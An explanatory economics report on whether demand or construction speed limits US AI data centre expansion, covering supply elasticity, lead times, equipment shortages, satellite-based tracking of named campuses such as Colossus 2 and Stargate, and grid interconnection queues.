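# Does Demand or Construction Speed Limit Data Centre and Factory Expansion?

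## What would it mean for demand, rather than construction speed, to be the limit?

A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses many computers and the equipment to power and cool them. Since 2023, technology companies in the United States have rushed to build more of them, mainly to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and the biggest sites now need as much electricity as a city. Demand for chips, gas turbines, transformers and electricians has surged as a result. Economists call this a demand shock, meaning a sudden, large rise in what buyers want and will pay for. Builders and manufacturers may respond by producing much more, or they may produce roughly what they would have anyway, at higher prices and with longer waiting lists. The elasticity of supply measures where a market falls between these two outcomes.

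Demand is the limit if one more buyer with money would soon get one more data centre at roughly the going price, and construction speed is the limit if that buyer could only outbid somebody else or join the back of the queue. The answer depends on what counts as "soon". Nobody can order a city's worth of computing for next month at any price, and hardly anyone doubts that twenty years of high prices would produce a great deal of it, so the dispute is about the years in between.

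### What a data centre contains and costs

The computers stand in racks, metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. One standard rack from the chip maker Nvidia holds 72 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, and draws over 100 kilowatts, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. A rack in an ordinary data centre draws about 10 kilowatts. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove all the heat from the Nvidia rack, so coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which chillers or cooling towers cool outdoors. Electricity comes from the grid through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage, or from a power plant on the site, often a set of gas turbines. Some sites use both. Diesel generators provide backup if the main supply fails.

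Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) puts the typical capital cost of a data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt (GW, one billion watts) of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of that, and the other $14 billion goes on land, buildings, cooling, electrical equipment and construction labour.

The industry counts gigawatts in several ways. Server power covers only the AI servers, "IT power" adds about 14% for other computing equipment, and "facility power" also includes cooling and electrical losses. The current version of Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, $26 billion of it for computing. This is almost certainly the earlier $44 billion estimate on a wider base, not a fall in price, because $44 billion divided by 1.14 is about $38 billion. Both versions come to about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility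 power.

Newer chips cost more. 許's *建1GW AI資料中心要470億美元！伯恩斯坦揭露輝達Vera Rubin天價建置成本* reports that the brokerage Bernstein expects a one-gigawatt site with Nvidia's next generation of racks, due in volume in 2027, to cost $47 billion. The estimate assumes 3,557 racks at about 220 kilowatts each, which adds up to only 0.78 GW, so Bernstein's gigawatt must include the cooling. The $47 billion should therefore be compared with Epoch AI's $30 billion, not its $44 billion, though part of the gap may come from different methods. In all these estimates, roughly two thirds of the money goes on computers. The transformers, turbines and cables that delay projects are a small part of the bill, which greatly affects what buyers will pay for them.

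### How supply responds to price

The definition is short:

**elasticity of supply = percentage change in quantity supplied ÷ percentage change in price**, over a stated period.

Suppose the price of transformers rises by 50% and stays there. Within a year, factories add shifts and ship 5% more, so the elasticity of supply is 5 ÷ 50, or 0.1. Buyers' total spending rises by 57.5% (1.5 × 1.05 = 1.575), and nearly all of the increase comes from the higher price. After four years, new factories have opened and output is 50% above its original level, so the elasticity is 50 ÷ 50, or 1. Because elasticity depends on the period measured, a figure quoted without one is incomplete.

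In the 1890s, the English economist Alfred Marshall used fishing to show that supply takes time to respond to demand. Within a day, the catch is fixed, so a rise in demand can only raise the price of fish. Over a season, crews can go out more often, and over years, people can build more boats. *Data Center Electricity Use II* (Kiesling, 2024) applies this idea to electricity. It gives 18 to 24 months for building a data centre in 2024, but up to 10 or even 20 years for new power plants and lines under American rules, so a data centre can be finished years before the power supply expands to meet its demand.

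There are good measurements of how time affects the other side of the market, the response of electricity users to price. *Electricity demand has not become more price-responsive* (2026) pools thousands of estimates and finds an elasticity of −0.16 in the short run, −0.33 in the intermediate run and −0.38 in the long run. The elasticities are negative because people use less when the price rises. The response roughly doubled by the intermediate run and then grew little, in part because much of a household's consumption depends on a building that already stands. These estimates cover consumers rather than builders, but they are a reason not to assume that every elasticity rises tenfold with time, as it did in the invented example.

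Prices can also stay fixed for a while. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) models how a shortage in one industry spreads to others. In its model, prices cannot adjust in the short run, and each customer gets a reduced amount in proportion to what it bought before. Real manufacturers often ration by making customers wait. If a transformer maker keeps its list price but increases its quoted delivery time from two years to four, it has effectively raised its price, and a calculation that uses only the list price will miss the increase.

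### Lead time and throughput

Lead time is the time between ordering something and having it ready for use. Throughput is the amount completed per year. A long lead time does not imply low throughput. A distillery that ages its whisky for twelve years can double its sales every year if, twelve years earlier, it was doubling the number of barrels it filled each year.

In symbols, with *t* for the date and *L* for the lead time:

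**completions(t) = starts(t − L)**

Here is an invented industry that doubles its starts every year and takes two years over each project:

| Year | GW started | GW completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 5 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 |
| 5 | 80 | 20 |

Completions also double every year. The lead time keeps them at a quarter of that year's starts, but it does not limit how large they can become.

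The American figures for 2027 illustrate this delay. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* says that the market-research firm IIR Energy expected about 37 GW of data centres to come into operation that year, but that on 4 August 2026 developers had not begun clearing land for about 20 GW of it. The median project takes about 18 months from land clearing to completion, so a site started the next day would open in February 2028 at that pace. The analytics firm SynMax therefore expected completions in 2027 to total in the low 20s of gigawatts. By that August, more money could do little to increase the 2027 total except speed up work already under way. The shortfall does not show how much capacity will open in 2029, which depends on what developers start in 2027.

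This assumes that the number of projects started each year can keep growing, but each start needs inputs such as skilled workers. A region with 100 specialist crews, each spending two years on a project, would finish 50 projects a year however many customers signed up. If the crews learned to finish in one year, the region would complete 100 a year. Faster construction raises throughput when it frees whatever input is scarce, and otherwise only finishes the same buildings sooner.

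A long lead time slows the growth of completions only if it keeps getting longer. If it grows by three months every year, projects that finish a year apart began only nine months apart, and an industry that doubles its starts annually will see completions grow by about 68% a year instead of 100%. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that AI companies face this problem. Renting chips takes almost no time, buying them takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. The paper estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year of lead time, enough to delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

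The argument assumes that investors will fund one step, wait to see what it earns, and only then fund the next. If so, longer lead times directly lower the growth rate. If investors instead pay for the next site before the last one is built, much of this effect disappears, and lead times mainly delay expansion. Epoch AI acknowledges that investors might find signs of success before products are finished, and that heavy spending might shorten lead times.

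### Why one missing part can stop everything

A data centre with 99% of its components can't do any computing if the missing part is its transformers. Economists call the input whose shortage limits output the binding constraint, because more of any other input would not raise output. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from New York University's Development Research Institute, reports that by 2026 the wait for a transformer had grown from 24 to 30 months to four or five years, and that nearly half of the 12 GW of data centres planned for that year faced delay or cancellation.

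*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* gives Bernstein's breakdown of a site's budget, in which transformers account for about 5%, generators and turbines about 6%, and uninterruptible power supplies, which bridge the seconds before a generator starts, about 4%. Transformers for a $38 billion site would then cost around $1.9 billion.

Suppose an owner has installed everything except the transformers. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* models the yearly cost of owning and running a one-gigawatt site at about $8.5 billion, with the purchase price spread over the life of the equipment. Its assumptions about consumption and price imply that electricity makes up only about $0.6 billion of this. The owner bears roughly all of the remaining $7.9 billion, or some $660 million a month, whether or not the computers are working. At that rate, it is worth paying triple for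 the transformers, an extra $3.8 billion, to avoid a six-month delay. An owner who waited to buy the chips until power was certain would lose less, but would still forgo any profit the site could have made. Paying more for electricity can be worthwhile for the same reason, since tripling its price would raise the site's yearly cost by about 14%.

A developer short of one part will rationally pay many times the normal price, but that does not necessarily give the country more data centres. If the transformer factories are full, the highest bidder gets a transformer that another buyer was waiting for. A single company can therefore often buy its way past a shortage that the industry as a whole cannot, so the success of one famous project is weak evidence about the total. The total rises only if the makers expand or the high price leads some other kind of user to do without. Once transformers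 are plentiful, something else will limit construction, perhaps turbines or electricians, with its own lead time and elasticity.

### Telling which side limits

An observer cannot see elasticity directly, but each kind of limit leaves traces.

| What to look at | Supply limits | Demand limits |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and rents | Rising | Falling |
| Orders | Long queues and backlogs | Cancellations |
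| Existing capacity | In full use | Standing empty |

By these tests, American data centres were in short supply in 2026. Construction costs rose 13% in a year, about three times the average rate of the past decade, according to an index from the project-management company Turner & Townsend, summarised in UA.News' *US data center construction costs rose 13% in 2026*. Nearly a third of the professionals in the company's international survey said that a utility connection typically takes more than two years, and only slightly more than a quarter thought their contractors had enough capacity for their current work. Prices rose most for the scarcest input, land with electricity available, which went up 51% in the main American markets, according to figures from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield reported in Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026).

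Data centres were short of builders, while the rest of the building trade had too few customers. Contractor's *Construction Commodity Prices Jump 13.3% as Materials Take Over Cost Pressure* found an average backlog of 11.0 months among contractors with data-centre work and 8.5 months among those without, while an index of architects' billings for commercial and industrial buildings stood at 46.7, where anything under 50 means decline. Some of the growth in data centres may therefore be reallocation of workers and materials from offices and warehouses. This is real growth for the people who want data centres, but it can't continue once there are no more workers and materials to move.

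None of the tests is reliable on its own. Prices can rise for reasons other than demand. The Contractor article attributes part of the rise in material prices to tariffs and a metal shortage, and dividing output by a price rise caused by a tariff would not measure supply elasticity. A project may be cancelled because the customer lost interest or because the power never came. Queues overstate demand because they include speculative applications. Business Report counts roughly 600 GW of proposed American data centres that still need power and 183 GW with signed agreements, and the smaller number is a much better guide to demand.

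The standard example of demand limiting expansion is the optical fibre that telephone companies laid around 2000, far ahead of the traffic to fill it. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes that network as eventually useful but often wrongly timed and financed.

The question is difficult because supply depends on what suppliers believe about demand. A factory that takes three years to build and twenty to pay for itself relies on future customers, so a manufacturer that fears a bust will let its order backlog grow instead of building. Every test in the table would then point to a shortage of supply, yet a twenty-year purchase contract might end the shortage. In that case, the limit would be future demand.

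*Growth by Intervention* (Bartha, 2026) describes how the Hungarian state spent heavily on housing subsidies and public works after 2010. Employment in construction rose from under 247,000 in 2012 to around 390,000 by 2023–24, and the sector's real output grew faster than in any neighbouring economy in the comparison except Romania. But construction prices persistently rose faster than prices in general, and output per hour in 2024 was back at about its 2000 level. Bartha attributes this partly to a shortage of skilled labour and partly to firms adding lasting capacity only for demand they expect to persist, which a politically timed boom does not guarantee. The study is descriptive and does not isolate causes, and the government also steered contracts to favoured firms, which could raise prices by itself. Even so, Hungary's experience suggests that a market can respond to higher demand with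 both more volume and higher prices.

Each new power plant also lowers the price that all the others receive, including those its owner already has. In the model in *AI for AI* (2026), it can therefore be optimal to stop building while demand is still growing. High prices may be necessary to attract new plants but not enough to get them built in time.

### Two positions

Demand would be the limit if money could soon overcome physical bottlenecks. Power and electrical equipment are cheap next to the computers they serve, so developers can pay several times the usual rate for them, or pay for alternatives that would normally be too expensive, such as a private power plant in place of a grid connection. Lead times can shrink too. Epoch AI notes that xAI finished its Colossus data centre in Tennessee in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes two years. A December 2025 newsletter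 by Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman and two colleagues, listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, called power "less of a bottleneck than you think". Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that the United States already has the electricity but has difficulty getting it to the sites. If that is right, the shortage is partly due to wires and rules. A shortage also raises the reward for ending it. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, make this point about a future rush for robots, where a large enough reward would give manufacturers a stronger reason to clear every bottleneck fast. On this view, supply responds slowly for a year or two and is elastic after that, so customers' demand for computing is the final limit on construction.

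The opposing view is that more money mostly raises prices. The best argument for it is that a data centre needs all of its inputs at once, so the input with the least elastic supply limits the whole project, however quickly the others respond. Colossus shows what one determined buyer can do, but it is little evidence of what happens when fifty bid for the same turbines and electricians. When a project has already drawn in every contractor in a state and its neighbours, "you just can't move physically any faster", says Michael Guckes, chief economist at the data firm ConstructConnect, quoted by Jacobs in *Data centers are now the fastest-growing part of US construction*. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a severe near-term supply crunch in electricity. Manufacturers who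 doubt that the boom will last have good reason to take the higher price without expanding their factories. If they do expand, the new capacity may arrive after the rush is over, by which time buyers will have spent years paying more for much the same quantity.

Both sides can accept that supply was tight in 2026. They disagree about how much supply responds within three to five years of a price rise, and about whether any input that developers cannot replace stays scarce for that long.

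## How fast are large US data centres being built?

The rush to build large data centres began in 2023, so there are about three years of construction to measure, but not yet a full five-year response. Announcements are poor evidence of construction because a company can announce a gigawatt of capacity before it has land, power or a customer. Satellite images of cleared fields and finished roofs are better evidence, and several research firms now use them to count data centres.

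### How Epoch AI dates a site

Epoch AI combines satellite images with permits and company statements, and looks for three milestones at each large American campus:

- **Start of construction:** land clearing or building work appears in an image or a local permit.
- **First operation:** documents show the site drawing power, or images show a finished building with its cooling and power equipment. Without direct evidence, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between the completion of the roof and this date, to allow for fitting out the interior and installing the racks. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, it moves the date back.
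- **1 GW:** the campus can draw at least 1 GW of facility power, which includes cooling. More buildings may still be under construction.

The power estimates mostly come from cooling equipment, which usually stands outdoors where a satellite can see it. Analysts count the chillers or cooling towers and their fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and work back to the computers inside. Epoch AI uses two formulas:

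**IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

**facility power = IT power × peak PUE**

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to the power used by its computing equipment. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, the method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit.

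Epoch AI once calculated an unrealistic power capacity of 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. It now expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a campus listed at 1,000 MW probably has between about 700 and 1,400 MW of IT power.

The dates also contain errors. Low-resolution images are available roughly every three days, weather permitting, but sharp ones are sporadic, so a site may pass a milestone weeks before anyone notices. Some companies call a site operational when it first draws power, and others when its computers come online. In November 2025, Epoch AI judged that two buildings in Abilene, Texas, were probably fully operational on 26 September. Its later figures put the campus's IT power on that date at 105 MW, about enough for one building.

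### Times for named campuses

Among the sites that Epoch AI tracked in late 2025, going from the start of construction to 1 GW took, or was projected to take, 1 to 3.6 years. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, its second data centre in the Memphis area. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for the shell of an ordinary data centre in most American markets, the same range that Kiesling gave for building one in 2024.

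Epoch AI also forecast when five campuses would reach 1 GW. Its later estimates of IT power, multiplied by its standard PUE values, give a rough check on those forecasts:

| Campus | Forecast for 1 GW | Estimated date reached | IT power, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | February–March 2026 | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (xAI) | February 2026 | April–June 2026 | 1,246 MW |
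| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft) | March 2026 | Not yet | 636 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | May 2026 | Not yet | 676 MW |
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | May–November 2026 | 824 MW |

New Carlisle was one or two months late, and Colossus 2 was two to four months late. Prometheus was at least six months late unless its power has been underestimated, which is possible given the margin of error. Epoch AI had called the Atlanta site borderline from the start, so it may never have been due to exceed 1 GW by much. Outsiders made all five forecasts, so a missed date could just as easily reflect a forecasting error as a construction delay.

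Even so, Colossus 2 seems to have taken about 14 to 16 months, which is longer than the 12 months the company projected but still less time than an ordinary shell usually takes.

### The record for a single site

Since mid-2024, the record for the most powerful AI data centre has doubled about every ten months, according to Epoch AI. A Google campus in Nebraska held the record in August 2024 with 237 MW of IT power. New Carlisle reached 398 MW in June 2025 and 910 MW in March 2026, and by late November Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW. The first and last of these figures alone imply a doubling time of 11 to 12 months, slightly longer than the ten-month trend.

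The sites already under construction imply that growth will slow. The largest projected figure in Epoch AI's data is 2,263 MW, at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin in May 2028. Growth from 1,246 MW to that size would mean a doubling time of about 20 months. But the projections exclude sites where construction hasn't started, and a developer who started in early 2027 and built as fast as xAI could finish before Microsoft does.

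A record for one site could also rise because companies put more of their computers in the same place, so totals are better evidence. They also rose quickly. The five campuses in the table had a combined IT power of about 1.1 GW at the end of November 2025 and 4.4 GW a year later. They are today's largest sites, so they must have grown faster than the industry as a whole, but the extra 3.3 GW, or more than 4 GW with cooling, is still a large amount of construction.

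### Capacity added each year

The United States added about 11 GW of data centres in 2025, according to SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), which draws on weekly satellite monitoring. Developers originally claimed they would open nearly 600 projects in 2026, totalling over 30 GW. By April, SynMax thought about 200 projects and 10 GW were likely. It later forecast additions in the low 20s of gigawatts for 2027. These forecasts suggest that annual additions will stay roughly flat in 2026 and then double in 2027.

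Other counts differ on 2026. Sightline Climate, which sells data on energy projects, found that a record of nearly 6 GW came online in 2025, and one of its analysts said 2026 was on track to beat that, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Sightline's worldwide total is little more than half of SynMax's total for the United States alone. Sightline covers only data centres above 50 MW announced since 2024, so it must be missing a lot of construction.

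Capacity under construction fell in 2025 for the first time since 2020, from 6.35 to 5.99 GW, according to figures from the property firm CBRE cited in Business Report's *Is America's data center boom slowing down?*. CBRE is almost certainly counting a narrower market than SynMax, whose 11 GW of completions in one year is nearly twice what CBRE had under construction. The fall doesn't seem to reflect a loss of customers, since only 1.4% of the space in the main markets was vacant, a record low, and developers reported delays with permits, zoning and power.

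According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, American investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking was 1.4% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the first quarter of 2026, double the 0.7% from before the boom. Most of that money buys computers, so it is a poor measure of construction. Some of the increase also reflects higher prices.

### Forecasts of delay

In February 2026, Sightline Climate forecast that 30% to 50% of the capacity due that year would not open on time. According to *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026), which gives the basis for this forecast, developers planned to open at least 16 GW in 2026 across about 140 projects. About 5 GW of this was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no visible progress, even though a large data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. In 2025, 26% of the expected capacity was delayed.

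Press accounts often changed what these numbers meant. Sightline Climate (2026) describes the forecast as covering global capacity, but TechSpot applied it to the United States and wrote that the projects would be "delayed or canceled". Wang's forecast was about delay, and Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations among the 777 projects in its database. A separate US figure of about 12 GW appeared in a Bloomberg article in April and is almost certainly the source of the 12 GW in New York University's account of transformer shortages.

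Sightline's forecast is hard to reconcile with its figure for capacity under construction. If 30% to 50% of the 16 GW were delayed, 8 to 11 GW would still open. With 5 GW under construction, another 3 to 6 GW would have to go from no visible work in February to completion by December. Either Sightline was too optimistic about those sites or it had undercounted the ones already being built.

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, argue that Sightline undercounted the data centres under construction. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells a competing forecast, and they found that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. They also argue that Sightline's database is weighted towards large projects announced by inexperienced developers, which are the most likely to be delayed.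 Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by about 1% for data centres that large cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5% for those that other companies build and lease out.

An unchanged forecast can still be wrong, and SemiAnalysis has an obvious interest in criticising a rival. But the argument about coverage is consistent with the gap between Sightline's worldwide total and SynMax's US total. Wang also agrees that smaller and newer developers have the worst delays, according to Latitude Media. The 30% to 50% forecast is therefore best read as applying to well-publicised projects, and is probably too pessimistic for the industry as a whole.

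SynMax's evidence of delay is harder to dismiss because it comes from observing the sites. It found that about 40% of American AI data centre projects due in 2026 risked finishing more than three months late, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The projects included sites for Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI said its construction was "on schedule", and its partners Oracle and SB Energy also denied any delay.

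In the same spring, SynMax reported that builders were getting faster. Among 138 projects due to open in 2025, the median time to completion was five months shorter than for earlier projects. Very large sites were finishing at least as fast as smaller ones. SynMax credits standard modular designs, closer control of suppliers, and temporary structures that let companies install computers before the permanent building is ready. The fastest project in the study was a site where Meta began clearing land in April 2025 and put chips in large fabric tents. Meta's average across 11 projects was still slower than the industry's.

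Both findings can be true. A project is late if it takes longer than its owner promised, and promises became more ambitious as construction sped up. For example, a builder that used to promise 24 months and take 24, but now promises 14 and takes 19, builds five months faster than before but finishes five months late. The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because SynMax's median excludes extreme delays, though it also excludes the fastest temporary projects. Developers of most of the 2025 sites ordered their equipment before the worst shortages. Wang told Latitude Media that these sites had probably been planned two or three years earlier, and she expected projects due in 2026 to have a harder time.

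### OpenAI's Stargate sites

Stargate is a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank to build data centres for OpenAI. In April 2026 it had seven American sites, with over 9 GW of planned facility power between them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) gives their status at the time:

| Site | Planned GW | Construction began | Projected completion |
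|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Q2 2024 | Q3 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 | Q4 2025 | Unknown |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Q1 2026 | Q4 2028 |

Abilene was the only campus in operation, with about half of its eight buildings running. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), it had 824 MW of IT power by early November, which corresponds to all eight buildings. The campus therefore took about 15 to 18 months to begin operating after construction started, and roughly two and a half years to reach full size. The other five should take about three years each, although their identical completion dates look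 more like a shared assumption than separate estimates. If the dates are roughly right, OpenAI's partners will finish one campus in 2026 and five more in 2028. This increase comes from building more sites at once, since each site still takes years to complete.

In early 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Stargate's Abilene campus to 2.1 GW. According to Epoch AI, it decided to put the capacity at other locations. Microsoft then made a deal with Crusoe, the company building the campus, for a 900 MW site next door, so another customer took up the same amount of capacity that OpenAI had given up. Epoch AI now lists the site as a Microsoft project that should start operating in September 2027.

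The dispute over Shackelford County is partly about what counts as finished, and the actual disagreement is over a delay of some months to one building. Tom's Hardware describes a ten-building campus due in the second half of 2026, and says that satellite images from early April showed six cleared plots, with construction on only one. But according to Epoch AI, the developer, Vantage, had promised only to hand the first building over to its tenant by late 2026, and the tenant would then have to make it operational. SynMax thought that this building might just be ready by the end of the year but that 2027 was more realistic.

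The New Mexico site is a much clearer case of delay. Developers originally planned to start operating it in late 2026, and in June Oracle was still telling investors that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there until 2029. The site was to run on its own gas turbines, split into two plants so that each would stay just below the pollution limit for a stricter permit. State officials doubted that either plant could stay below that limit. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute far less but still need gas. The state refused to let the only planned pipeline cross public land, and in May federal regulators began a full review of it. Oracle could pay for different generators, but none would help without the pipeline. Epoch AI still listed the site for completion in 2028 as of November, so the trackers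 disagree by at least a year.

### Why a missed date is weak evidence

Comparing construction with announced dates shows whether it met developers' hopes, not whether it matched what the industry would have built at a lower price. Announcing a project costs little and can attract customers and investors. Energy Abundance, a Texas developer, announced a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due in 2026, but Knuhtsen and colleagues found no sign of construction in satellite images. Another developer, Cloudburst, planned only 50 MW of a 1.2 GW campus for 2026, but some public forecasts counted all 1.2 GW. Counting such projects as delayed is a very poor way to measure how fast the industry can build.

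Wang told Latitude Media that developers also announce several sites at once to see which gets power and permits first. If a company announces four sites but always meant to build only one, the other three will be late or cancelled even if everything goes to plan. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, a project is more credible once it has at least two of land, power and permits, and more credible still when the developer has paid deposits on equipment.

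A serious project can also miss its deadlines and still be built quickly. A 300 MW campus in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius was supposed to have its first 50 MW after four months and 100 MW by the end of 2025. By mid-December it had about 25 MW. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the first 50 MW took 10 or 11 months, more than twice as long as promised but still very quick for the industry.

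Even if half of Sightline's 16 GW failed to open in 2026, the 8 GW that opened would be a third more than the nearly 6 GW of the year before. Developers can also plan data centres much faster than anyone could build them. In the last quarter of 2025, they added 25 GW to the American pipeline, according to figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie reported by Munis (2026). This was half as much as in the previous quarter, but more than twice what the country completed in all of 2025.

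Delays would be better evidence of inelastic supply if yearly completions stopped growing while prices kept rising. SynMax's figures for the United States, 11 GW in 2025 and about 10 GW in 2026, fit that pattern and are the best physical evidence that more spending mostly raises prices. But because data centres take years to build, the 2026 total mainly reflects decisions made in 2024 and 2025, and projects started at 2026's higher prices will mostly open in 2027 and 2028. If completions do reach the low 20s of gigawatts in 2027, the flat 2026 total will have reflected this lag. Another year near 10 GW would make it much harder to blame the delays on over-optimistic announcements.

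## Can developers buy their way past the electricity grid?

In the United States, developers can do little to speed up a grid connection by spending more, because applicants wait in a queue and can't outbid those ahead of them. Spending more helps them more when they generate power on site, since electricity is such a small part of a data centre's costs that they can afford very expensive ways of getting it.

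### How plants and large users join the grid

Power plants and large users wait in separate queues, but the process is similar. Works in Progress describes the steps for a power plant:

1. The developer asks the grid operator for a connection at a particular place, and joins the interconnection queue.
2. Engineers simulate the grid at peak demand with the new plant attached. If a line or transformer would overload, they estimate the cost of upgrading it.
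3. The developer sees the estimate and decides whether to go on. Almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point.
4. The operator works out how to connect the plant physically and gives the developer a second quote.
5. If the developer accepts, it signs an interconnection agreement and the utility starts building the upgrades.

Grid-connection agreements signed in 2023 took a median of 34 months to reach. The median plant's whole wait grew from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, and Advanced Energy United's *Interconnection Progress Report* (2026) gives 60 months for 2025. A plant that finished a five-year wait in 2025 had applied in about 2020, so the latest figure is a poor guide to how long a new applicant will wait.

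Data centres usually wait less time for a grid connection than power plants do. *The Compute Coalition*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), gives a wait of one to three years for the United States as a whole, three years for California and up to seven for Northern Virginia. But the queue for power plants affects data centres too, because a grid operator can't supply another gigawatt unless somebody can generate it.

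### Why the queues filled up

Regulators chose a first-come, first-served queue in the early 2000s so that utilities could not favour their own power plants over those of new competitors. The grid had plenty of room then, so the order hardly mattered. Applying cost almost nothing, and it was often the only way to find out what a connection would cost. Developers therefore applied in several places for the same project, or applied before they had a customer. As the queue grew, they had reason to apply even earlier, which made it longer still.

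Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025) found that by the end of 2024, developers had withdrawn 77% of the capacity that joined grid connection queues between 2000 and 2019, and only 13% was operating.

Withdrawals also create more work for projects later in the queue. Suppose engineers find that plant A needs a new line, and then study plant B on the assumption that the line will exist. If A withdraws, nobody builds the line, and the engineers may have to study B again. In one extreme case, a 242 MW wind farm was already running when a new study raised its bill for grid upgrades from $33.5 million to $99 million.

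Grid operators now ask developers for larger deposits and proof that they have land, and study projects in groups so that a single withdrawal has less effect. These reforms seem to be helping. According to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), developers withdrew a record 733 GW during 2025, and timelines improved in the first half of 2026. That still left 1,919 GW in the queue at the end of June. Data centres have filled their own queue in the same way. In Texas, they had asked for 143.5 GW by October 2025, although the state's main grid has never supplied more than 85.9 GW in total.

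The queue also stops high prices from bringing in new supply. PJM Interconnection, the largest American grid operator, holds auctions in which power plant owners offer to be available in a future year. Electricity suppliers paid $14.7 billion in these auctions in 2025, nearly seven times as much as the year before. Meanwhile, many gigawatts of renewable projects had been waiting in PJM's queue for five years or more. Works in Progress reports that connecting 30% of these projects would have cut the cost of the auction by 63%.

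Even at the higher prices, PJM's July 2026 auction fell 6,831 MW short of the capacity PJM thought it needed, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026). The actual shortage may be much smaller. PJM planned an extra purchase to fill the gap, but after utilities lowered their forecasts of demand from data centres and other large users, analysts at the bank Jefferies thought PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW, as Howland (2026) reports in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*.

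### Selling places in the queue

Works in Progress proposes auctioning a limited number of places in a faster study group. A developer with land, permits and a customer would bid more than one with a speculative project. Bids would also reflect factors officials can't easily score, such as whether the neighbours are likely to object.

PJM opened a fast track for large power plants on 31 July 2026, but developers can't bid for a place in it. According to Electricity Forum's *PJM Opens Fast Track for Large Generation to Ease Transmission Bottlenecks*, the fast track accepts up to ten plants a year, requires state support for the site, and aims to reach an agreement within ten months.

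Works in Progress compares its proposed auction of places in the queue to tradable fishing quotas, which moved fishing rights from the fastest crews to the most efficient ones. The quotas did not increase the supply of fish, and the auction would add electricity only if it moved projects that will be built ahead of ones that will later withdraw. Because so many projects withdraw, the gain could be large.

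However, an auction would not shorten the wait after the agreement, which is now the longer part. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that in 2024 the median plant needed 30 months to get its request approved and another 35 to start operating. For plants completed in 2007, the second stage took 11 months. Power developers in one survey named transmission construction as the main cause of delay. The rules therefore cause only part of the wait, and the rest depends on how fast utilities can build.

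### Connecting before the upgrades are finished

ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, lets power plants connect before grid upgrades are complete if they agree to reduce their output when the lines are full. It calls this "connect and manage". According to Works in Progress, this is a large part of the reason projects get through the queue faster in Texas than anywhere else. PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from ‘inefficient’ US grid queues* says another reason is that federal connection procedures don't apply to ERCOT.

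Other grids offer a similar option to connect sooner without guaranteed service, but developers have requested the slower, guaranteed service for 87% of the capacity in those grids' queues. A plant without guaranteed service can't collect payments for being available at peak times. Texas doesn't make such payments and instead lets electricity prices rise further during a shortage, so a plant there gives up less by connecting early.

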